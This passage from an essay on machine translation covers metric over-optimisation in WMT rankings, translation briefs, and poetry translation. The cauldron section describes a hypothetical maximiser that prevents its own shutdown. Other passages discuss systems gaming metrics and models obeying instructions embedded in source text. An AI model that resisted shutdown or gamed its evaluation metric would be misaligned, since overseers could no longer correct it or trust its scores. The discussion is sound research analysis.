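The automatic ranking was wrong again in 2025. It ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, which matches the 30 wins out of 31 in The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models*. But *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked it considerably lower than the top systems. It was still strong for its size of 7 billion parameters, placing in the top group for 10 language pairs among openly available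 systems of up to 20 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall, beating the other models in 14 pairs.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use reranking or MBR. Shy-hunyuan-MT isn't listed as using either, but its developers did use preference tuning, which trains a system on pairs of better and worse translations. If the better translation in each pair is chosen using a metric, preference tuning trains the system to raise that metric's score, much as reinforcement learning does. Preference tuning may explain the gap between the two rankings, but the competition can't show how much of the gap it caused.

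### Remedies

The most common advice is to evaluate a system with a metric that played no part in building it. This works poorly if the second metric makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely for learned metrics because they share training data and architectures. Pombal and colleagues tested this advice on every pairing of the 2024 Tower system with one of its competitors, using soft pairwise accuracy to measure agreement with human rankings. COMET, the metric used in building Tower, scored 0.828. MetricX and CometKiwi both scored 0.822, so switching to either would not have helped. chrF, a very different kind of metric, scored only 0.596.

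Combining metrics during training has worked better. Yan and colleagues trained the English–German system on both BLEURT and BERTScore, and the hotel reviews disappeared. They measured repetition by the entropy of the outputs, which would be log₂ 3003, or 11.55 bits, if all 3,003 translations were different. The entropy was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 with both metrics. Mixing the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on reference translations also prevented the collapse. But the evidence that quality improved comes from other automatic metrics, so a weakness that all of them share would not show up.

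Combining metrics for evaluation is less reliable. The 2025 ranking that put Shy-hunyuan-MT first generally used five: two language models acting as judges, two learned metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and one that does not. Although systems had to score well on several kinds of metric, the ranking still differed from the human one.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which learns how COMET's scores normally relate to those of other metrics, using translations that nobody selected with COMET. For a system that did use COMET, it replaces the COMET score with one predicted from the other metrics. If COMET gives a translation 95 but the other scores normally go with an 88, MintAdjust uses 88. In the main test, it agreed with human rankings no better than plain COMET (0.828 for both), although it did slightly better among the strongest systems (0.685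 against 0.678). The best of 18 variants reached 0.866, but picking it on the same test data may have inflated its score, which is the kind of problem MintAdjust is meant to correct.

When developers know about a particular weakness, they can train the metric to penalise it. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra translations in which they had damaged a number or name, and lowered the scores of these examples. Its general agreement with human ratings hardly changed. They then measured how well the numbers in MBR translations matched those in the source texts:

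| Method | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with original COMET | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Beam search | 95.9% | 95.7% |

Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation without using a metric, remained clearly better. The penalties reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

A hospital could instead check numbers separately and send any mismatch to a person. The simple script that Amrhein and Sennrich used for this wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for example when "3 pm" became "15:00". That false alarm rate is tolerable for medicine labels. But such a rule catches only the errors its author thought of, and a system trained hard to raise the score will make others.

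Human evaluation has the best record, since it revealed the problem in both competitions. It is too slow to score every candidate during training, so developers mostly use it afterwards. Even then, metrics can affect which systems people evaluate. In 2025, WMT had too many entries for people to evaluate them all, so the organisers used the automatic ranking to select some. An over-optimised system could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT again promised human evaluation.

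### When people prefer the result

Developers can still benefit from optimising metrics. Amrhein and Sennrich cite an experiment by Markus Freitag and colleagues in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT to those from beam search, provided the underlying system was strong enough. Training a system to raise its score on the same metric produced the hotel reviews. Choosing from candidates that a good system wrote is much safer than letting training change what the system writes, probably because it puts less optimisation pressure on the metric.

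Training on a metric can also help. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) describe Direct Quality Optimization, a form of preference tuning that replaces human preferences with a metric that needs no reference translation. Its developers report improvements that human evaluation confirmed. Translations improved in all of the system's languages, even when the tuning covered only some of them. This suggests that the system learned something general about translating, because exploiting the metric's quirks in the tuned languages would be less likely to help in the others.

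The 2025 competition results support the same conclusion. The Algharb system used both MBR and a reference-free metric, and human evaluators ranked it first for English to Chinese. GemTrans, which used reinforcement learning, placed between first and fourth for English to Italian. Neither result isolates the effect of these methods, because the teams also chose their own base models and training data. But they show that a system can use such methods and still do well with human judges.

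Using a metric only to select training data is an even weaker form of optimization. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on the 80,000 English–Chinese examples that CometKiwi had rated highest out of 10 million, and another on 80,000 chosen at random. The first model scored better on all nine metrics they used, and its BLEU score was 26.2, compared with 21.7 for the second. BLEU works very differently from CometKiwi. Because CometKiwi chose among translations that already existed, the system had no direct way to search for the metric's mistakes.

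Optimisation is therefore most likely to help when the system is already good, the search is limited, and the candidates differ enough in quality for the metric to notice. In the example with normally distributed errors, the real share of the apparent gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. This is one half if they are equal, but only 4% if the candidates differ in quality a fifth as much as the metric errs. Better systems may therefore gain less from the same metric, since more of their candidates are good and the differences between them are small. The competition data are consistent with this: COMET's agreement with human rankings was 0.828 across all of Tower's 2024 competitors, but 0.678 when Tower faced only the strongest ones.

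## Can a plain-language request replace a formal specification?

Most people who use a language model as a translator type something like "Translate this into English" and paste in their text. This is usually enough to get an English version instead of a summary or an explanation of the French grammar. For the hospital warning, the request makes it clear that the English must forbid the medicine, but not whether "le patient" means one patient or all of them, who will read the English, or what to sacrifice if the text has to fit on a small label.

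### Translation as a bounded service

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI need not be a single machine with its own goals, and that a large collection of services, each doing a limited job, could provide the same benefits. Translation was one of his main examples, because a translation system could contain an enormous amount of knowledge about the world and still be safe.

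His argument starts from the fact that a translation system takes in one text, puts out another, and stops. Translating well requires broad knowledge. Nobody can translate a history of chemistry without knowing some history and some chemistry, so developers have good reason to supply that knowledge. But if they train the system only to produce good translations with little computation, training tends to remove any computation used for other aims, because it is wasted. So the knowledge helps the system translate and need not lead to long-term plans.

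Drexler also pointed out that nobody in this process writes down what translating is. Developers choose training texts, an objective, a computing budget and a measure of efficiency, and the task is implicit in those choices. He thought this would hold for much larger jobs. Other researchers had worried that a machine told to cure cancer might kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replied that cancer research is thousands of separate tasks, which could be done by different systems, none needing a formal definition of human welfare. People could supervise the parts that the law already requires them to supervise, such as clinical trials.

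Existing systems show that developers can build a good translator without a formal definition of translation. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular output is correct, and the training texts are a poor guide if they contain systematic mistakes. Limiting what the system can output also doesn't limit what a nurse does after reading a warning whose "not" was left out in translation.

A general-purpose model keeps to the task less reliably than a system that can only translate. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) found in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* that a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, sometimes answered a question instead of translating it. A model may also follow instructions in a source text instead of translating them.

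Looking back in 2023, Drexler thought language models had mostly supported his argument. One general technology was providing many separate services, and prompts and further training kept it to each task, imperfectly but within limits. But he had expected more specialised systems, and he conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought. A model without goals could also play the part of a machine planning world conquest if prompted to.

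Some readers objected that bounded services can't supply everything people will pay for. Someone who wants more money by any means has an open-ended goal and may prefer an agent that pursues it without supervision. Translating a leaflet has a natural end, so conclusions about translation may not apply to the tasks that worry people most.

### Filling a cauldron

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drawn a much gloomier lesson from a simpler task in 2017. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Suppose a programmer gives a capable machine this goal:

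$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The machine chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of U, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. After a few buckets, this probability may be 99%, since the cauldron could have a leak or the machine could have misjudged the water level. Another bucket might raise it to 99.9%, and standing guard might raise it to 99.99%. U subtracts nothing for these extra steps, so the machine never has a reason to stop. It even has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because a machine that is off can't refill a leaking cauldron.

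If the programmer subtracted 0.1 for a wet floor, the machine would keep the floor dry but still wake the neighbourhood to gain another 0.001. Every consequence that people care about needs its own term, because the machine will sacrifice anything the programmer forgot for a tiny gain in probability.

"Translate this warning" would cause the same trouble if someone built a machine to maximise the probability that its English was correct and let it act freely in the world. It could repeatedly telephone the hospital to ask what the French meant, or persuade the hospital to replace the French with something easier. Drexler's translator can do neither, because it can only return a text. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since an imprecise goal is much less dangerous in a system that produces an ordinary translation and stops than in a machine that pursues the goal as far as possible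 by every available means.

Language models reopened the argument because they handle requests like this one sensibly. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that GPT-4 could already tell acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones about as well as most people. For example, anyone could ask it whether a flooded workshop was an acceptable result. He thought this was close to having a usable function that rates outcomes as people would, which Soares and his colleagues had expected to be very hard to write down.

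Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted a clever machine would understand people. They said the difficulty was getting it to act on that understanding. Barnett accepted that they had not predicted a failure of understanding, but said he was arguing that people could now extract a statement of human values from a machine and use it, which was more than the machine privately knowing what people meant.

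Barnett's point seems right for ordinary cases. It is less secure if someone then trains a powerful system to maximise such a model's rating, because the rating becomes a proxy and can be over-optimised like any other metric. In translation, a model's performance can fall short of its understanding even without heavy optimisation.

A request to translate can fail because the model has not learned what the words mean, because it does not apply what it has learned while translating, or because the user has not said enough for anyone to choose the right version.

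### Does the model understand the words?

Larger models have little trouble with the word "translate" itself. Merx and colleagues counted how often a model produced the wrong language or no translation. For Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, this happened less than 0.6% of the time in each of the five languages the team studied closely. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate was between 2.4% and 7.5%, depending on the language.

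The words inside the source text are harder. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) tested whether models could pick the meaning of an idiom from five options, so that guessing would score 20%:

| Model | Idioms in | Idiom alone | Idiom in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Korean | 57.9% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Turkish | 63.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | English | 84.9% | 93.9% |
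| Qwen2.5-32B | Turkish | 37.3% | 69.2% |

Newer models probably do better. But a model can interpret an English request perfectly and still get a third of the Turkish idioms in the text wrong, and the user can't tell this from a sensible reply to the request.

### Does it use what it understands?

In *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases that a model could explain but not translate. They had GPT-3.5-turbo translate 100 difficult sentences in each of six translation directions, and a professional translator marked the mistranslated words. The model then explained those words, and the translator judged whether each explanation was correct.

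| Direction | Mistranslations | Correctly explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 19 | 5 |
| Chinese to English | 25 | 4 |
| English to Estonian | 26 | 7 |
| Estonian to English | 53 | 17 |
| English to Icelandic | 22 | 5 |
| Icelandic to English | 34 | 10 |
| All | 179 | 48 (27%) |

So in about a quarter of its mistakes, the model had the knowledge it needed. The exact share is uncertain because only one translator judged each direction and the test used sentences that several systems had already translated badly. One explanation for part of the gap is that asking about a particular phrase directs the model to it, whereas asking for a translation of the whole sentence does not.

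The team's remedy, called DUAT, supplies that attention:

1. The model translates the sentence.
2. It compares the draft with the source and lists words that it may have mistranslated.
3. It explains each of these words in the target language.
4. It revises the draft using the explanations. The program drops an explanation if an automatic metric prefers the translation without it.

This removed between 71% and 88% of the failures, depending on the direction. Most of the rest remained because the model never listed the words as difficult. The average COMET score also rose, from 76.45 to 78.27, but this is weaker evidence than the translators' judgements because the last step also uses a metric from the COMET family.

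*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, using sentences from novels that contain culture-specific expressions. One is a Chinese saying that literally means "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives", for which English has "speak of the devil". The models answered multiple-choice questions about how to render such expressions. On a seven-point scale for conveying the author's meaning, Qwen2.5-72B's translations averaged 5.11 for sentences where it had answered every question correctly and 4.52 for the others. Knowing the answers helped, but some translations were still poor. This is partly unsurprising, because recognising "speak of the devil" in a list is easier than thinking of it.

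Having a model reason before it answers has had mixed results in closing the gap. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to translate step by step, its COMET score fell by about two points. Yuan and colleagues compared five newer models with and without their built-in reasoning mode and found small gains, from 0.09 to 0.18 on the seven-point scale. Bao and Carpuat report that built-in reasoning has generally done worse than direct translation, and that reasoning helps only when someone designs the steps for translation, as DUAT does.

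*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. The reasoning models in the study typically cut the text into segments and translated them in order, without comparing alternatives or returning to earlier segments. Even Command-A-Reasoning, the most exploratory model, considered another wording for only about 1.6 segments per text. A model that works this way uses more words to translate without examining what a difficult phrase means.

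Models can also fail in the opposite direction, when the prompt overrides what they learned in training. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models false dictionary entries for common Mandarin nouns, such as one defining the word for "programmer" as "apple", and had them translate sentences containing those nouns. Given only the entry, the models used the false meaning 82% of the time. When told to rely on their own Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, they still used it 60% of the time, and seven of the nine did so in most of their answers.

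That prompt is a little odd because it states a rule after telling the model to ignore it, and a human translator might also wonder what the writer wanted. But the models often adopted the false meaning even when the rest of the sentence was plainly about a programmer. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%, so the models responded to doubt in the wording. If a hospital supplies its own glossary, one wrong entry could do more damage than having no glossary, and an instruction to use common sense would not reliably fix it.

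### Is the request complete?

Even a model that understands every word of a request and uses what it knows may lack the information to tell which task is meant. In 2022, Alex Tamkin and colleagues studied this problem with instructions and examples that fit more than one task. Suppose every sentence about a person indoors is labeled X and every sentence about an animal outdoors is labeled Y. The labels could depend on the subject or the location, and a case such as an animal indoors is needed to show which. Only models that combined the largest size with training from human feedback came close to people, or did better, at working out which task the tester meant.

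If nothing indicates which of the possible tasks is meant, the model has to fall back on a default. Yuan and colleagues measured this default for translation by asking models for a plain translation, one that keeps closely to the author's meaning, and one that reads naturally and serves the same purpose for its new readers. The plain translations were usually more similar to the versions that kept closely to the meaning than to those written to read naturally.

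Asking for the reader-first version had mixed results. GPT-4o's naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94, but its fidelity score fell from 5.10 to 4.94. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all five qualities measured. These scores came from another language model, GPT-5-nano, and matched human ratings only moderately, though about as closely as the human raters matched each other. Still, a user who writes only "translate" has probably chosen fidelity over naturalness without knowing it.

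The right translation depends on facts outside the text. *Be My Cheese?* (2025) praises a system that translated "Singles Day" into Korean as "Pepero Day", a local holiday popular with single people. This choice is clever in an advertisement for chocolates but would be a mistake in a news report about Chinese online sales on Singles Day. The English words are the same in both cases, so even a skilled translator can't tell from them alone which version to write.

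### How professionals complete it

Professional translators get the missing information from their clients and record it in a specification, also called a translation brief. Skopos theory (from the Greek for "purpose"), which Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer founded in Germany, supports this practice. According to Kayano and Sugawara, earlier theorists mostly asked whether a translation was equivalent to its source. Skopos theorists ask whether it serves its intended purpose, so one source text can have several very different correct translations.

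Standards help clients remember what to decide. ISO 11669 gives international guidance for translation projects, and ASTM F2575 is an American counterpart. Kayano and Sugawara drew on ISO 11669 and other standards to make their own list. It has entries for the regional variety of the target language and for cultural adaptation, which would have settled the case of Pepero Day.

Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics definition, which goes back to Alan Melby and colleagues, the quality of a translation depends on the client's brief. A good translation has the "required accuracy and fluency", and the parties decide how much of each they need. A one-paragraph English version of a ten-page report can therefore be an excellent translation if the client ordered a summary.

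The definition also says that the specifications are negotiated, but the people who use the translation may not take part. A drug company and its translator might agree, without consulting patients, that a leaflet should sound reassuring, and "should not take this medicine" would meet their agreement. The definition also requires a translation to take its end users' needs into account, but someone has to judge what those needs are.

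### One sentence, two briefs

A French nurse might say, "Ben, le patient devait pas prendre ce médicament, je crois." "Ben" is a hesitation, like "well", and "je crois" means "I think". The difficult part is "devait pas", which can mean that the patient wasn't supposed to take the medicine or that he probably wasn't taking it.

Suppose the sentence occurs in a television drama, just after the camera has shown the medicine and a chart that forbids it. Then suppose that a real nurse says it as a witness in court. The two clients might write these briefs:

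| | Subtitle | Court record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | let viewers follow the story | let the court weigh the evidence |
| Audience | the general public | a judge and lawyers who know no French |
| Length | at most 40 characters | no limit |
| Omissions | anything the picture makes clear | none |
| Ambiguity | choose the reading that fits the scene | report every plausible reading |

For the subtitle, a translator could write the 30-character line "He wasn't supposed to take it." It leaves out the hesitation and doubt, which the actor's face can show, and it doesn't name the patient or the medicine, which viewers have just seen.

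For the court, the translator could write "Well, the patient wasn't supposed to take this medicine, I think", with a note that the French may also mean "the patient probably wasn't taking this medicine". The difference could decide the case, because the witness is either describing a prohibition or guessing about what happened.

Each version would fail under the other brief. The court version is too long for the screen, even without its note. The subtitle would make a hesitant witness sound confident and hide the second reading from the judge. Yet "Translate this into English" doesn't specify which version is wanted, and a competent person could defend either.

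The briefs also make some requirements easy to check. Anyone can count to 40, and an English-speaking editor can see whether the subtitle suits the scene. But only someone who knows French can check that the court record leaves nothing out, and a translator can report the ambiguity in "devait pas" only if she notices it, because the brief covers only what to do with a meaning once she has found it.

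### Do briefs improve machine translations?

In the largest test so far, Merx and colleagues added a short instruction about purpose and audience to each request. For the English sentence "I am glad that you agree", the instruction described a casual, sarcastic message between two friends. Without the instruction, the model wrote a stiff French sentence with the formal "vous", but with it the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement."

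The team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to give each translation two scores from 0 to 100. One was for preserving the meaning, and the other, which they call adaptedness, was for suiting the purpose in the instruction. Across five languages and the three larger Gemma models, instructions raised adaptedness by 10.2 points and the meaning score by 2.6. The effect depended heavily on the kind of text:

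| Kind of text (27-billion-parameter model) | French | Indonesian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +21.0 | +26.1 | +19.9 |
| Speech | +12.4 | +16.2 | +11.6 |
| Literature | +7.7 | +12.0 | +8.0 |
| News | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

These are changes in adaptedness on a second, larger set of texts. Merx and colleagues suggest that models write in the formal style of their training texts by default. If so, an instruction would help with a chat message but add little to a news report, which is already formal.

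The ten-point gain in adaptedness partly reflects the extra information in the brief. The judge always saw the brief, even when scoring a translation from a model that had not, so that model lost points for missing a purpose it was never given. The comparison does show that models can follow a brief. The 2.6-point gain is more modest evidence of better translation in the ordinary sense, though the judge saw the brief when scoring that too.

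The two scores can also differ. "Finalement" means something like "in the end", so the French message implies that the friend took a while to agree. This suits the sarcasm but adds a detail that isn't in the English sentence. Conversely, a human rater gave one Khmer translation 100 for meaning but only 50 for adaptedness, commenting that it was perfect but "the tone is too harsh". The judge's adaptedness scores correlated well with human ratings for French (0.82) but much less well for Khmer (0.54), with only one rater per language.

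Studies with human judges are smaller but mostly have similar results. Kayano and Sugawara gave ChatGPT the same 33 corporate statements with a basic prompt and with a full brief. One professional evaluator found fewer errors with the brief, and the weighted score fell from 1.04 to 0.70. The other evaluator found almost no difference (1.28 and 1.29). Eighteen readers slightly preferred the versions made with the brief. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Spanish news translated into Chinese, the prompt with a brief got the best human scores on all four articles. The prompt's language made no difference.

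That last result seems to conflict with the near-zero effect on news in the larger test. One possible explanation is that the Spanish study was designed around particular readers, language learners who use AI tools to read the foreign press, while an instruction that only identifies a text as news adds no new information. Four articles are too few to be sure.

Conventional metrics would have missed most of the improvement, and a developer who relied on them would conclude that briefs make translations worse. A recent version of COMET and a version of chrF both gave lower scores to the translations with instructions in all five of the languages that Merx and colleagues examined in detail. In Kayano and Sugawara's study, CometKiwi scored Google Translate above every version that people liked better.

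Briefs can make small models much worse at translating. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version failed to produce a Javanese translation 7% of the time without a brief and 45.5% of the time with one, often because it answered in Indonesian. Further training on a larger model's translations lowered that rate to 4%.

For the 12-billion-parameter model, an instruction also worked much better than examples. Five translations of similar sentences raised adaptedness by 2.9 points on average, compared with 11.1 for an instruction of a sentence or two. Other ways of choosing examples may work better than the one the team tried, but a designer who has only labelled cases has a harder job than a user who can write "this is a message between friends".

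Descriptions of the situation mattered more than direct instructions such as "use an informal tone", which suggests that the models could often work out the style once they knew the situation. Merx and colleagues therefore had two of the models write their own briefs. Each model read the English paragraph around a sentence, described the likely setting, audience and tone, and translated the sentence with that description as its instruction. These briefs produced 71% of the gain in adaptedness that the human-edited briefs had produced for one model, and 80% for the other. Showing the models the paragraph alone had produced almost no gain.

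A model can write its own translation brief only when the surrounding text contains the necessary clues. A paragraph of chat shows that two friends are talking. A hospital warning on its own contains no such clues, so the model has to guess or ask.

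## What counts as translating a poem?

A translator who keeps the meaning of a hospital warning has done most of the job. But a poem also has sound, rhythm, line length and tone, which readers may value more than its literal meaning. A definition of translation based only on sameness of meaning leaves these out.

In autumn 1537, the French poet Clément Marot wrote a get-well note in verse to Jeanne d'Albret, a sick girl of seven or eight. It begins "Ma mignonne", roughly "my sweet". The web page *A une Damoyselle Malade*, named after the poem, prints the French alongside English versions from *Le Ton beau de Marot*, a 1997 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. One of these, a literal version by Hofstadter, turns "Guérison / Recouvrez" into "Health / Recover", which is accurate but unlikely to cheer up a child.

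The French has 14 rhyming pairs of lines. The literal version keeps only one, because "day" and "stay" happen to rhyme, as "jour" and "séjour" do. To restore any of the others, a translator has to change a word, and the new word has its own meaning, length and stress. Marot's lines have only three syllables, so there is hardly any room to make up for the change elsewhere, and a translation rarely keeps the sound, metre and meaning together.

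### Is poetry untranslatable by definition?

The linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), argued that any language can convey any factual content. If a language lacks a word, its speakers can borrow or build one. For example, speakers of Chukchi, a language of northeastern Siberia, came to call a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap."

Jakobson thought poetry was different because grammar and similarities of sound carry meaning in it. Boris Pasternak called a book of poems *My Sister Life*, which is natural in Russian, where the noun for "life" is feminine. The Czech noun is masculine, so it can't naturally be called a sister, and this reduced the book's Czech translator, the poet Josef Hora, to despair. Jakobson concluded that "poetry by definition is untranslatable" and that only "creative transposition" is possible, which means making a new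 poem out of the old one.

Jakobson's conclusion that a poem can't be translated depends on what he meant by translating. Patrick Zabalbeascoa, a translation scholar, comments that translation in Jakobson's essay is close to defining a word. If so, the conclusion is no surprise, since definitions don't reproduce a poem's effect, just as defining "lullaby" doesn't put a child to sleep. Zabalbeascoa also notes that Jakobson says little about creative transposition. *The 'Stylistic Challenge'*, a study of Jakobson's theory and literary translation, finds that the theory doesn't settle what criteria people use to prefer one literary version to another. A translator who accepts the theory therefore knows to write a new poem, but not which features of the original to keep.

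Hofstadter uses the word "translate" more broadly. In an essay for the magazine Inference, he describes a paragraph of fake Swedish he wrote in August 2022. Apart from some short common words, it consists of nonsense words with Swedish-looking endings. He rendered the phrase "hultsamt och multsamt" as "hultish and multish". Google Translate produced "merry and merry", and DeepL "hulky and overcast". Hofstadter argues that a faithful translation would need funny invented words that look English, because the invented words are the point of the text.

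Jakobson would presumably have called this creative transposition, so the two men disagree partly over what to call it. But the example is still a problem for any definition based on what a text states, because the fake Swedish states nothing. By that standard, any other nonsense would translate it equally well.

### Hofstadter's list

Hofstadter took up Marot's poem in the summer of 1987 and kept translating it for almost ten years, according to Christine Chollier (2019), in *Marot et Marotte au pays de la traduction*. His book contains more than 60 versions, most of them his own. It also lists the properties that a translator should try to keep:

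1. The poem has 28 lines.
2. Each line has three syllables.
3. The main stress falls on the last syllable of each line.
4. The lines form rhyming couplets (AA, BB, CC and so on).
5. The sense is out of step with the rhymes. Lines 1 and 2 rhyme, as do lines 3 and 4, but lines 2 and 3 belong together in meaning, and so do lines 4 and 5.
6. Midway, the poet switches from the formal "vous" to the familiar "tu".
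7. The last line repeats the first.
8. The poet puts his own name in the poem.

These requirements are far more precise than "keep the style", and anyone can check most of them by counting. Here is how they apply to "My Sweet Dear", which Hofstadter calls his first completed translation, and to "Fairest Friend" by Robert French, a professional translator:

| Property | "My Sweet Dear" | "Fairest Friend" |
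|---|---|---|
| 28 lines | yes | yes |
| Three syllables per line | yes | yes |
| Stress on the last syllable | yes | yes, though "To dine on" is awkward |
| Rhyming couplets | yes | yes |
| Sense out of step with rhymes | partly (not in lines 9–14) | mostly lost after the opening |
| Change from "vous" to "tu" | no | no |
| Last line repeats the first | yes | yes |
| Poet's name | "Douglas" | "Clement" |

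The name is hard to judge. Hofstadter wrote the English poem, so "Douglas" is the poet's own name, but the girl's letter now comes from a different man.

The change of pronoun is hard to translate because modern English has only "you". Neither "My Sweet Dear" nor "Fairest Friend" marks the change, but Hofstadter's literal version does, by switching from "you" to "thou". But "thou" now sounds old-fashioned and even solemn, which is nearly the opposite of how "tu" sounds in the French.

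None of the eight properties concerns what the poem says, so a poem on a different subject could satisfy all of them. The two versions differ much more in content than in form. Marot tells the girl to go and eat jam, and warns her that she will turn pale and lose her plumpness if she stays ill. Robert French keeps the jam, the paleness and the lost weight. Hofstadter replaces them with buttered bread that makes a mess in bed and eyes that might glaze over.

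"Fairest Friend" therefore has about as many of the formal properties and much more of the content, so most ways of adding these up would put it first. Yet *A une Damoyselle Malade* calls "My Sweet Dear" the best version, praising its content and atmosphere. Perhaps "My Sweet Dear" sounds more like an adult joking with a child. One could add playfulness to the list as a ninth property, but other readers may want to add more or drop some. *Marot's Beautiful Tone*, another web page about the poem, gives only seven properties and omits the fifth.

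Even if people agree on a list of what a translation should preserve, somebody has to decide how many lost rhymes are as bad as losing one detail, such as a pot of jam. Translators and readers disagree about this. Putting weights into a formula is useful because it makes one person's answer explicit, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept that answer.

### One concept, several extensions

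"Translate" seems clear in a hospital and unclear in a poem partly because people learn the word from cases that meet all its requirements at once. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses this kind of problem in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept to situations where the features it relied on no longer occur together.

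Sometimes there is only one sensible extension of a concept, as with a car painted a new colour, which is still a car. In other cases there are several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel, and Armstrong regards both as direct descendants of the old concept.

Armstrong gives the example of a system that learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the pictures can't show which one matters. If the system later becomes able to change the writing, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. He wants such a system to detect when the two features no longer match and to produce several possible interpretations of its goal.

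For leaflets and news reports, the same English text can usually state what the French states and also do the same job for its readers. Thousands of such examples wouldn't show whether "translate" means stating the same things or doing the same job. Extending the first meaning to the poem "Ma mignonne" gives a literal version, while extending the second gives a charming little poem that would please a sick child. Jakobson reserves the word "translation" for the first meaning and Hofstadter also applies it to the second, but both meanings give the same result for the hospital warning.

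There may be more than two features to distinguish. Armstrong describes pictures that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort the pictures by any single curve of either digit. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on what new pictures appear. Similarly, rhyme and syllable count may look like a single feature called "verse form" until a translator can keep only one of them.

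Following Armstrong's suggestion, a translation system could offer a literal version and a rhymed one and let the user choose. This would work well for someone who wants to read one poem. But a developer who wants to train or rank systems with a single score would still have to decide how much weight to give literal accuracy and rhyme.

### How language models balance meaning and form

*Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry* (Klumpp, 2026) measures the balance that different translators strike. Five language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, o4-mini and GPT-5) and the translation program DeepL translated Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German. Klumpp compared the results with five human translations from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

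One metric measures how much the stresses in each line would have to change to fit Shakespeare's metre. Another is an F-score for rhyme. A typical Shakespearean sonnet has seven pairs of rhyming lines, so a translation with five rhyming pairs, four of them in the right places, has a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/7 and an F-score of 0.67. Klumpp measured meaning with CometKiwi, which works without a reference translation, because human translators of poetry often put other things before literal meaning.

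DeepL's translations favoured meaning and the human ones favoured form, with the language models' in between. Asking for the sonnet's form improved the metre and rhyme of all five models' translations, though they usually lost some of the meaning. Asking for the meaning was less effective, raising the CometKiwi score for three models and lowering it for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often kept much of the form without being told to, while the others depended heavily on the prompt.

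GPT-4o could improve the form further by revising its own translations. Its metre then came close to the human translators', but its rhymes did not. In the few poems that Klumpp inspected by hand, prompts that produced stricter form often also produced bad grammar or lines that made no sense. CometKiwi is an imperfect measure of meaning in poems because it was trained on ratings of ordinary translations and may penalise the freedom that verse requires.

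Jiao and Sun (2026), in *From Shijing to English and German*, put the weights into an explicit formula. They had seven models translate 160 poems from the *Shijing*, the oldest collection of Chinese poetry, and scored each translation t as

$$Ovl(t) = \alpha \cdot Acc(t) + (1-\alpha)\cdot Lit(t)$$

Acc, for accuracy, is the share of the poem's difficult expressions for which the translation contains an accepted rendering near the right line. A *Shijing* specialist compiled the 1,195-entry list. Lit, for literariness, is the average of three numbers: the share of lines that rhyme, how much of the original's line repetition survives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating of imagery and atmosphere. Jiao and Sun set α to 0.5, so accuracy and literariness count equally, and say that others may adjust it.

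| Model | Accuracy (English) | Literariness (English) | Overall (English) | Overall (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.655 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5 | 0.480 | 0.656 | 0.568 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.506 | 0.625 | 0.566 | 0.483 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 0.475 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.479 |
| Spark-4.0 | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.505 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.407 | 0.590 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.247 |

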